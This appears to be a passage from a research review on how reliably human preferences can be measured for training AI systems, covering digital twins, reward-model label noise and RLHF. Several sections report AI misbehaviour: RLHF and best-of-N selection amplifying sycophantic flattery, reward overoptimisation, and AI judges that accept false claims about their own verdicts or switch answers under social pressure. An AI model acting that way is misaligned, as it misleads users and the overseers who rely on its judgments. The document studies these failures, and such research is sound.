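Some of the largest recent tests of individual prediction use digital twins, which are language models given a person's earlier answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. A digital twin has no feature weights to interpret, but researchers can test its predictions the same way they test a fitted value model's.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They held back each participant's answers to 88 questions, which came from classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of whether people would buy products at various prices. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the participant's "twin", predicted these answers from the rest. The participants answered the same 88 questions again in a fourth round, which opened two weeks after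 the third.

People's repeated answers matched their original ones with 81.7% accuracy, and the twins' predictions were 71.7% accurate. Toubia and colleagues report the ratio, about 88%. However, their accuracy measure gives partial credit on questions with a numerical scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 is 83% accurate. Random guesses are therefore often close, and they score 59.2% overall. The twins closed only 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's repeat accuracy.

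Newer language models haven't improved much on this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) ran the same tasks on several models and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. It also tested whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people. On individual questions, most correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks, they were no higher than random answers could produce.

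Some of the twins' errors come from making more sensible choices than the participants did. In one question, a flu kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the original twins did. An assistant trained to satisfy these twins would misjudge many of the people they represent, although a developer might reasonably not want to reproduce this choice.

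### Interviews and surveys

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the model more information about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and views. The participants then completed several questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and family. They answered them again about two weeks later.

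In the newest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a participant's interview, survey answers or both, and had it predict that person's answers to 150 survey questions. They removed the answer to each question before the model predicted it, and also removed survey questions that closely matched something in the interview. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

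| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the survey |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based only on demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but the interview and survey together added about 12 percentage points.

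The 79.5% isn't a ceiling, though, because many of these questions have more than two options. In that case, the noise ceiling lies between 79.5% and its square root, 89%. The combined simulation therefore achieved between 45% and 67% of the possible improvement over guessing the most common answer.

Predicting this well doesn't require a frontier model's full knowledge. Decision trees, a much simpler method, reached 72.6% from the other survey answers and demographics. But Park and colleagues trained the trees on about 840 other participants' answers to each target question. The simulations don't need those answers, so a developer can use them, unlike the trees, for questions that nobody has answered.

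Measurement noise, which lowers correlations (attenuation), explains part of the remaining error. On survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree", the simulations' predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.64. People's answers in the two rounds correlated with each other at 0.76. Correcting for noise in both the predictions and the answers raises the 0.64 to 0.74, so the simulations capture the lasting part of these attitudes fairly well, but not completely.

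This was a same-session test, since the simulations received and predicted answers from the same round. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the second round, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

Park and colleagues ran the simulations twice for 200 participants and found them much more consistent than the people they imitated. Simulations based on interviews repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs. In a set of economic games, the figures were 89% for the same simulations and 53% for the participants.

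Repeating their own answers consistently does not make the simulations better measurements. A program that answers "agree" to every question repeats itself 100% of the time, but its answers contain no information about anyone. In the games, the simulations repeated most of their own choices but could barely predict which participants would be more generous than others.

A person's second answer to the same question is new evidence about what they think, but a simulation's second answer comes from the same model and the same information about the person as its first. If the model wrongly infers from an interview that someone distrusts banks, it will probably make the same inference on every run. Averaging ten runs would remove some random variation but leave this error, whereas averaging ten of the person's own answers would get closer to their usual view.

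The same applies to simpler value models. A kidney model with fixed weights always gives the same patient the higher score, even if the participant was distracted during the one session that produced the weights.

High consistency can also hide uncertainty that a developer needs to know about. Someone who picks one option 60% of the time would look decided if their simulation chose it every time. A developer could instead ask the model for the probability of each answer and check these probabilities against the person's repeated answers.

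### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, harder test with the Twin-2K-500 participants. The researchers invited them to 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. They compared the answers of the 1,784 people who took part with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes.

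| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model achieved 88% of its improvement over random answers without any personal information. Giving it hundreds of a person's answers in addition to their demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

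The correlations are slightly more encouraging, since the full set of answers did help the twins tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.20 is still low, and noise in people's answers probably isn't the main reason. If each outcome had a reliability of 0.5 and the twins' answers had no random error, the corrected correlation would still be only about 0.28.

The twins weren't very accurate about groups either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the group average roughly as well.

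These results look much worse than those for the General Social Survey, but the studies differ. Park and colleagues used a newer model and predicted attitudes from a long interview and closely related survey questions. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, which is closer to how a deployed assistant would use a person's recorded values. A developer can't assume that accuracy on familiar topics will carry over to new situations.

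### Replacing new measurements

If digital twins were accurate enough, developers could ask them new questions instead of going back to the participants. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human data the twins could replace. Its statistical method combines a smaller human sample with many of the twins' predictions, and uses the human answers to correct the predictions' average error.

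The method saves human data only if the predictions can tell people apart. For an experiment with two conditions, this means that the twins must predict who will give higher or lower answers than others in the same condition. If r is the correlation between people's and twins' answers within conditions, then even with unlimited predictions,

largest possible reduction in variance ≈ r²

If researchers planned to question 1,000 people but reached only 900, r² would have to be above 0.1, or r above about 0.32, to make up for the missing 10%.

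Wang and colleagues calculated r for 12 comparisons in the Twin-2K-500 data, using the original twins' predictions. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. They then repeatedly hid some of the human answers and tried to recover the lost precision. With 10% of the original sample missing, all 500 attempts on each comparison failed.

Getting the average effect right didn't help the twins predict individual answers. In an experiment on how wording affects willingness to take risks, the change of wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But within each condition, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who was more willing to take risks. In the comparison with the highest correlation, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

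The original twins ran on an older model, so Wang and colleagues also tried newer ones on a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. These responses should have been easier to predict, because party membership is directly relevant. The best model, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. Predictions this weak could replace a few percent of the participants at most, so a developer who wants to know whether a user's values have changed still has to ask the user.

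### Choices with real money

In the tests described above, people answered questions with little or nothing at stake. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money. The players decided how much to share, whether to trust a partner and whether to cooperate.

Interviews and surveys did not improve these predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulation was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group average in each game. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21 on average.

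Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and the combined simulation's predictions averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.44 for people's own repeated choices. Correcting for noise would not close this gap. For the interview simulations, which also averaged 0.11, the correction raises the correlation to only 0.19. Correlating each person's five choices with the simulation's five choices gives a higher average, 0.45 for the combined simulation. But people tend to hand over more in some games than in others, and a model can score well on this measure by predicting those differences between games.

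Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when money or reputation is involved. If so, longer interviews may not help much, and developers would do better to observe some actual choices.

### Health decisions

Health economists have compared stated and real choices more directly. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between described options, such as vaccines with different side effects and prices, and can often decline them all. Researchers fit a model to these choices and use it to predict how many people will take up a real product or service.

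Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, combined the results of six papers that compared predictions from discrete choice experiments with what people did. The models correctly identified 88% of the people who took up the option (95% interval 81% to 92%), but only 34% of those who declined it (95% interval 23% to 46%).

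Suppose 50 out of 100 people would accept a vaccine. At these rates, a model would correctly identify 44 of them, but also predict that 33 of the other 50 would accept. It would forecast 77 acceptances instead of 50, and be right about 61 people. If 80 out of 100 would accept, the model would be right about 77 of the 100, which is worse than the 80 it would get right by predicting that everyone accepts.

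Saying yes in a survey takes no effort, while a real vaccination takes time and may hurt, so people might overstate how often they would accept a vaccine even if their answers correctly show which one they prefer. In that case, a developer could keep the fitted trade-offs between features and use data on real uptake to correct the overall tendency to accept. The pooled figures don't show whether that would be enough, because a model could also have the trade-offs wrong.

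Kidney choices don't have this problem, since participants can't decline to choose. But a similar bias could affect a chatbot's users. They might say in a survey that they want to hear about every risk of a medical treatment, then stop reading when the chatbot lists the risks.

### Moral decisions

Researchers can rarely observe people making the moral choices they ask about, because those choices involve killing people or letting them die. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used a milder dilemma. The researchers told participants that five mice were about to get a very painful but non-lethal electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that.

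Participants who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to leave the five mice to be shocked as those who faced the real button. Participants' answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the real button. Each person made only one real decision, so noise in that decision would have weakened any correlation. Noise is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups, though, because random errors should have affected both.

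The usual dilemmas may also be a poor measure of what people value, because saving more lives always requires doing something, while following the rule against killing means doing nothing. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of a well-known theory of moral judgment, objects to classifying people's values on this basis. Someone who dislikes intervening would appear to care less about the number of lives saved, and might act differently if intervening meant giving a mouse a painful shock rather than causing a person's death.

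Unrealistic stories are another problem. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* cites evidence that people are less willing to break moral rules when a dilemma's options or their consequences are implausible. People's judgments about a runaway trolley also differ depending on the role of the person acting. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved the dilemma to a more familiar context and found that this difference reversed, although both versions were hypothetical. A developer who wants to predict moral decisions in hospitals should therefore ask about realistic hospital cases.

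When hypothetical and real choices disagree, either may be the better target. Some people who press the button may be acting on values they couldn't access when they only imagined the mice. Others may be panicking, or doing what they think the experimenter wants. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. A model fitted to her stated preferences would predict her actual orders badly, but she might still want her assistant to follow it. Developers therefore need to decide whether they want to predict what people will do or represent what they endorse. To represent what people endorse, developers can show them the conflict between their answers and their actions, and test whether the model predicts which one they stand by.

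## What unreliable parameters do to the trained system

How much a flawed value model degrades the system trained on it depends on how many answers are wrong and on whether the errors are random or lean in one direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 15% of their labels flip at random, perhaps because of misclicks. The recorded share for A is then

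0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.27, but A still scores higher than B. Random flips multiply a preference's distance from 50% by 0.7 here (1 − 2 × flip rate), so no preference crosses 50% unless more than half the labels flip. The developer can make up for the lost precision with more data, needing about twice as many labels (1 / 0.7²) as with no flips to find out which of two nearly equal options people prefer.

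Now suppose that 60% of people prefer A, but the wording of the question draws attention to B's strong point and lowers A's share to 45%. The fitted scores then rank B above A. B gets a majority about 82% of the time with 100 answers and 99.9% of the time with 1,000, so collecting more data makes the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

Systematic errors do less harm when they don't change which option is preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded preferences. Average accuracy on one benchmark was 84.3% with clean data, between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematic shifts in the grades, and 75.7% when half the labels were made arbitrary. One likely reason is that a rater who exaggerates every preference by one grade still picks the right option.

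Random errors can also bias the parameters if some questions are noisier than others. *CleanRM* (2026) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argue that preference data has this uneven noise. Suppose the kidney participant from earlier (0.08 per life year, 0.4 per dependent) often misreads the line about dependents, so their answers flip 30% of the time when the patients differ only by two dependents, but 5% of the time when they differ only by ten life years. With enough answers, the fitted weights settle at about 0.07 per life year and 0.15 per dependent. A dependent then appears worth about two life years instead of five. A system using these weights would favour a patient with three more life years over one with an extra dependent, while the participant would favour the patient with the extra dependent.

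### How optimisation enlarges errors

If β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

log-odds of A over B after training = log-odds before training + [score(A) − score(B)] / β

With β at 0.1, training multiplies every score difference by ten. If a system starts out producing A and B equally often, and 60% of people prefer A, the two kinds of error have very different effects:

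| | No errors | 15% random flips | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded share preferring A | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Score of A minus score of B | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| How often the trained system produces A | 98% | 94% | 12% |

The random flips cost four percentage points. The wording effect leads the system to give the less popular answer 88% of the time.

Optimisation also amplifies the effect of rare errors. Suppose one answer in 100 flatters the user, and the reward model wrongly scores flattery above everything else. A developer who samples a single answer will get flattery 1% of the time. If the developer instead generates 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N, they will get flattery 47% of the time.

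Errors that average zero don't cancel out when answers are selected for high scores. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error with the same spread as true quality, then on average half of the top-scoring answer's lead comes from error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true quality first rose with further optimisation, then stalled or fell. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how far a developer should optimise, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

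In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this process for chatbots that agree with whatever the user believes. To a first approximation, training makes a chatbot agree more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers to the same prompt. A bias in raters' preferences can create this gap in scores. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires the developer to know about the bias.

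Training on imperfect scores can still improve a system. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all possible answers correctly, the ideal trained system will be better than the one it started from, even if the score differences are wrong. The paper also shows that certain training penalties can preserve the ranking when fewer than half the labels flip. However, its noise model assumes the flip rate doesn't vary with the content of the options, so it doesn't cover the kidney participant who misreads dependents.

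### Inferring values from a wrong model of the person

Wording effects are only one way people depart from the model a developer fits. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much damage such departures can do in general, using systems that infer what people want from their actions by assuming that people are more likely to take better actions. They measured the error in this assumption by the KL divergence between assumed and real behaviour, which is zero when the two have identical probabilities, and the error in the result by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

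Their first result is that a tiny bias can cause an arbitrarily large error. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes what the person wants, with values near 0 favouring low numbers and values near 1 favouring high ones. The person behaves exactly as the system assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are about a billion times more likely than the system expects to pick from a very small interval around 1. The system sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0.

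For the bias to count as small, the interval must be narrow enough to hardly affect the person's overall behaviour. If it is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it less than 0.1% of the time. The system makes this mistake only after seeing choices the person almost never makes, and a second session would almost certainly look different. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they built the bias around the observed actions and that such cases are unlikely in practice.

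Their second result is more encouraging. Under certain assumptions,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values. One assumption is that a single set of parameters fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Kidney choices seem to fit this description, since a higher weight on life years always favours the patient who would gain more of them. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, because moving up is best when the reward at stake is low or high and not when it is in between.

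The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value. The bound also allows large errors when c is small, which happens if the questions barely identify the parameters.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulations. In one set, simulated people moved through a grid towards a distant goal of unknown value, past lava and a closer, smaller reward. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about later rewards. In another set, simulated pilots landed a spacecraft, and the system had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others were still learning to fly. In each case, small errors in the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

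The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a model to imitate them. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as Hong and colleagues adjusted the assumed behaviour from near-perfect play towards the imitation of the players. However, a real developer doesn't know the right answer, so they can't adjust their assumptions straight towards it. Each experiment also had just one unknown parameter, so the results may not carry over to a value model with many weights.

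An earlier paper, *Human irrationality* (2021), found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. A person who looks only a few steps ahead may choose a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A system that assumes the person plans far ahead but chooses noisily would infer that they don't much want the larger reward.

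Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic than earlier researchers. They argue against measuring error by the distance between parameters because two reward functions can be very close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They also argue that the data rarely single out one reward function. Using a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, they find that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead to a very large error.

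For example, a reward function might include a huge bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the delay. The two cancel out at the correct discount rate and don't affect what the person does. At a slightly different rate, they don't fully cancel, and if the bonus is big enough, the difference outweighs everything else the person wants.

This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' experiments, which allowed only a narrow range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the range may avoid some of their negative results, provided it still includes the true reward function. They also report that assuming the wrong noise level does no harm for the standard models, because it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not their order. This result applies when a person's answers are all equally noisy, but not when the noise is uneven, as in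 the kidney example.

### Swapped choices

The experiment on swapped chatbot responses described earlier is one of three in *Aligning to Illusions*, by Wenbin Wu. The 50 participants each made 20 choices, and Wu swapped four of each person's choices on the page that asked for a justification. Participants didn't object to 91% of the swaps, and 39 of them didn't object to any.

Only 21% of the justifications fitted the swapped response and 34.5% still fitted the original choice, so these people may have had real preferences. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either, such as those that called the response good. Nine participants described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to it at the time.

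A person can prefer one response and still find something good to say about the other. The page also showed only one response, so people had to remember the text they had chosen to notice the swap. The swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show how the person made it. But Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, so an accepted swap can change even a preference the person already had. A direct test would be to show participants the same pairs again a week later and check whether they returned to their original choices.

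The experiment does show that raters are poor at catching errors in their own recorded choices. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that affected the preferred response in nearly half the examples and went undiscovered for months. Asking raters to review their labels may not catch that sort of mistake.

The second experiment tested whether AI judges would be better. Fifteen language models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. When a follow-up message calmly thanked them for choosing the response they had not chosen, nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33% of trials.

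Wu then had the models give only a label in their first reply, so they had no reasoning to refer back to. Four models accepted significantly more swaps, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly all the swaps. So some models seem to have relied on their earlier explanation, while others could apparently recover their choice without it.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other response was much better, the median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. These rates suggest that asking an AI judge to reconsider is a bad way to check its verdicts. They don't measure the error in ordinary AI labels, because developers normally ask a judge for one verdict and don't argue with it.

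### Corrupted labels and the reward signal

Wu's third experiment used about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot answers from the AI company Anthropic. To corrupt the labels, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes (86 million and two billion parameters) on the results and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

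Wu measured the reward signal as the average margin:

margin = score of the answer that people preferred − score of the other answer

The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, changed much less, because a reward model whose margin on a pair shrinks from 2 to 1 still picks the same answer.

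Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11.3% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It must therefore have gone from right to wrong on about 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs whose ranking reversed |
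|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

These figures are for the smaller model. Wu's description of accuracy as virtually unchanged is too strong for the higher levels of corruption. With half the labels swapped, the data contain no information about preferences, and accuracy falls to chance. The clean model was only about 17.4 points above chance, so a fall of 4.5 points removes about a quarter of that margin.

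A smaller margin doesn't always mean the reward model is worse. Flipping 16.3% of labels lowers the log-odds of a 90% preference from 2.20 to 1.21, a fall of 45%, but the same answer stays ahead. The reversed rankings are better evidence of damage, because a developer can compensate for small margins by weakening the penalty in training but can't recover a lost ranking.

The effect also depended on which pairs were swapped. When Wu swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is surprising because the Bradley-Terry model implies that reversing a 90% preference should do more harm than reversing a 55% one. Other researchers should replicate the result before developers rely on it.

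To see how corrupted labels affect a system's output, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. The clean reward model then graded the picks. Picking with the clean model improved the average grade by 0.335, but with half the labels swapped, the improvement was about zero. Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. Adding answers can't lower the highest score, so a rising score doesn't show that a system is improving.

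In this test, the clean model was both a competitor and the judge, so the results show how far the corrupted models departed from the clean one, not how much people would have minded. Wu also didn't run full reinforcement learning, which might enlarge the errors further. The larger model tolerated about twice as much corruption as the smaller one, but the two have different architectures, so size may not be the reason. Commercial reward models typically have seven billion parameters or more and could behave differently.

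It is also unclear how noisy the "clean" labels were. Wu estimates that 10–15% of them were already wrong, based on 63% agreement between raters and researchers. But if both groups made independent errors about the same underlying preferences, that agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. Without repeated ratings from the same people, it is hard to tell which figure is closest to the true rate.

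### Whether errors average out

Many developers have far more labels than any of the repeat studies collected. There is good evidence that with that many labels, individual inconsistency hardly matters if the errors are random and independent. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then added Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Reward models trained on these noisy labels still chose better answers as the amount of data grew, in roughly the same pattern as without noise.

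Making up for noise this way can take a lot of data, though. In the pattern Aouad and colleagues found, each tenfold increase in data brings a slightly smaller improvement than the one before, and they suspect that the pattern takes more data to become clear when labels are noisy. They tested noise only on reward models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. More importantly, the simulated raters shared a single set of values and made independent errors, so the experiment didn't test what happens when many people make the same mistake.

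Random errors can be harmful in other kinds of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied systems trained on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, and found no safe level of noise. Performance fell measurably even when 20–30% of labels were wrong. This kind of training may be more sensitive to errors because it has no reward model to average over many people's judgments.

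Large datasets don't fix errors that raters share. If the instructions lead most people to read "helpful" as "informative", a million labels will contain the same misreading as a thousand. Adding raters doesn't reveal the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters working under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which agreement checks won't remove. To detect a shared error, a developer has to change whatever might be causing it, for example by giving a random half of the raters different instructions.

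An assistant that adapts to one user doesn't benefit from averaging over many raters. Using data from other users would make its estimates more stable but would also pull them towards the average user, creating a systematic error for anyone with unusual values.

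## Deciding whether to train on the parameters

A developer who has tested an elicitation task still has to decide what to do with the results. It helps to agree on the rule before collecting any answers:

1. State what the system will use the parameters for, for whom, and for how long.
2. Set a pass mark for each test.
3. Run the tests.
4. Accept each parameter, repair the task and test again, restrict the parameter to less demanding uses, or reject it.

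Developers who choose the pass marks after seeing their results will be tempted to pick ones those results meet. The usual labels for intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) make this easy, because different labelling scales use different cut-offs.

This procedure is a proposal that combines the methods in the earlier sections, not an established standard. A partial precedent in medicine is the US Food and Drug Administration's 2009 guidance on patient questionnaires, which lists ICCs and the time between tests as key considerations but, as Qin and colleagues point out, doesn't recommend a formula. For RLHF, Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question how little testing would be enough to meaningfully improve the data. This suggests the field has not settled on a rule, although individual developers may have their own.

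### Pass marks for different uses

Health researchers often require a reliability of at least 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for comparing individuals. *Psychometric properties of the mock interview rating scale for autistic transition-age youth* uses these thresholds for a scale that rates practice job interviews. *PROMIS-deaf profile measure* applies them to the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) of health questionnaires in American Sign Language, which 100 people answered twice, seven to ten days apart.

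The cutoffs are conventions, but there is good reason to require higher reliability for individuals than for averages. Suppose a system only needs to know whether a user's weight on some feature is above or below average. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, estimates with a reliability of 0.70 put 18% of people on the wrong side, and estimates with a reliability of 0.90 still put 10% there. Averaging greatly reduces the noise. At a reliability of 0.70, the noise is 0.55 standard deviations in one person's estimate but only 0.04 in the average of 200 people, provided their errors are independent.

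| Use | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|
| One model for everybody | The group average stays within a set margin across sessions and wordings |
| Comparing groups | Reliability of at least 0.70, and evidence that the groups understand the questions the same way |
| Adapting to one person | Reliability of at least 0.90, and accuracy in a later session close to the noise ceiling |
| High-stakes decisions about one person | The marks for adapting to one person, plus evidence from real choices |

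The lower end of the 95% interval, not just the estimate, should meet the threshold. For example, Mkrtchian and colleagues' interval for loss aversion was too wide to show whether the parameter meets even the 0.70 threshold.

The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report on school testing, warns that measurement uncertainty is particularly important in high-stakes decisions about individual students. High reliability isn't enough for high-stakes decisions, because people may answer consistently and still act differently from their answers. When developers can't observe real choices, as with transplants, they can test how well the model predicts people's later choices in realistic cases and limit the system to giving advice.

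### Matching the repair to the fault

If a parameter fails, the right repair depends on the reason.

| Fault | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few informative questions | The task can't recover the parameters of simulated people | Ask more questions, or better ones |
| Answers vary from day to day | People match their own answers more often within a session than between sessions | Add sessions |
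| Too little data per person | Individual estimates are noisy but the group average is steady | Pool data across people |
| Forced choices | People choose almost at random on some pairs | Allow "no preference" |
| Wording effects | Equivalent wordings produce different answers | Reword the question |
| Careless raters | Some people contradict themselves even on easy pairs | Weight raters by consistency |
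| Random label errors | Mismatches remain on pairs with a clear preference | Use noise-robust training |
| Remaining uncertainty | The parameter's interval is still wide | Carry the uncertainty into training |

Pooling moves each person's estimate towards the group average:

pooled estimate = group average + reliability × (person's estimate − group average)

Suppose the group values a dependent at five life years, one person's answers imply ten, and the reliability is 0.6. The pooled estimate for that person is eight. Pooling reduces the average squared error by 40%, but a person who really values a dependent at ten life years will, on average, get an estimate of eight.

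### Weighting raters

Developers can judge a rater's consistency by comparing the rater's answers with other people's or with the rater's own earlier answers. The two methods can give opposite results for the same rater.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares raters with each other. Its method assumes that each pair of chatbot answers has one true preference. It guesses the true preferences, estimates how accurately each rater reports them, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Pairs the raters disagree on then count for less in training. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the pair counts about 58% as much as one they all agree on.

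This improved most of the systems that Huang and colleagues trained. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model trained on the same data fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Just dropping the pairs that raters were least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half of the full improvement.

"Reliable" here means agreeing with the inferred preference, which mostly comes from other raters, so someone with a minority view can get a low score even if they would give the same answers again. If a rater disagreed with the majority on most pairs, the method could count their vote for one answer as evidence for the other. Huang and colleagues say that the true preference is a statistical device, not meant to impose a single correct answer, but a system trained on it will still favour the majority's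 view. Most of the lowest scores in their larger group of raters belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score may just reflect too little data.

Checking raters' consistency with themselves, rather than with each other, avoids penalising dissent. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten participants which actions they would want a robot to take in 1,800 scenes. It showed each participant 20 scenes twice, without marking the repeats, and weighted each participant in the benchmark's overall score by the agreement between their first and second answers. It used these weights for evaluation, not training, and 20 repeats give only a rough idea of one person's consistency.

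Dropping inconsistent raters altogether is riskier, because their views may differ from everyone else's. Suppose 100 raters are fluent in the language of the task and 100 are not. Among the fluent raters, 60% prefer answer A and 90% pass a consistency test. Among the others, 35% prefer A and 50% pass. Before filtering, A gets 47.5% of the votes. If passing is unrelated to preference within each group, A gets 51% after filtering and becomes the majority choice.

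Developers should therefore check who would be left and whether any majorities would change before dropping any raters. In this example, reweighting the remaining raters so that each group again counts for half brings A back to 47.5%. Translating the task might do more good, since it could help the less fluent raters answer consistently.

### Self-consistency monitoring

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much repeated questions reveal about a rater's care. In their model, a rater considers some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest:

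repeat agreement = 1/2 + care × (1 − wobble) / 2

Care is the share of comparisons that the rater considers properly. Wobble allows for inconsistency in careful answers, which match with a probability of 1 − wobble/2. Solving for care gives

care = (2 × repeat agreement − 1) / (1 − wobble)

If a rater's answers match 86% of the time and wobble is 0.1, care is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8.

The developer can't estimate wobble from the repeats alone, so they have to assume a value. The formula can then greatly underestimate the care of raters who face close calls. The kidney participant's answers to a close call match only 52% of the time, so with wobble set at 0.1 the formula gives a care of about 4%, even if this person thought hard about every choice. Repeating pairs on which most people have a clear preference reduces the problem.

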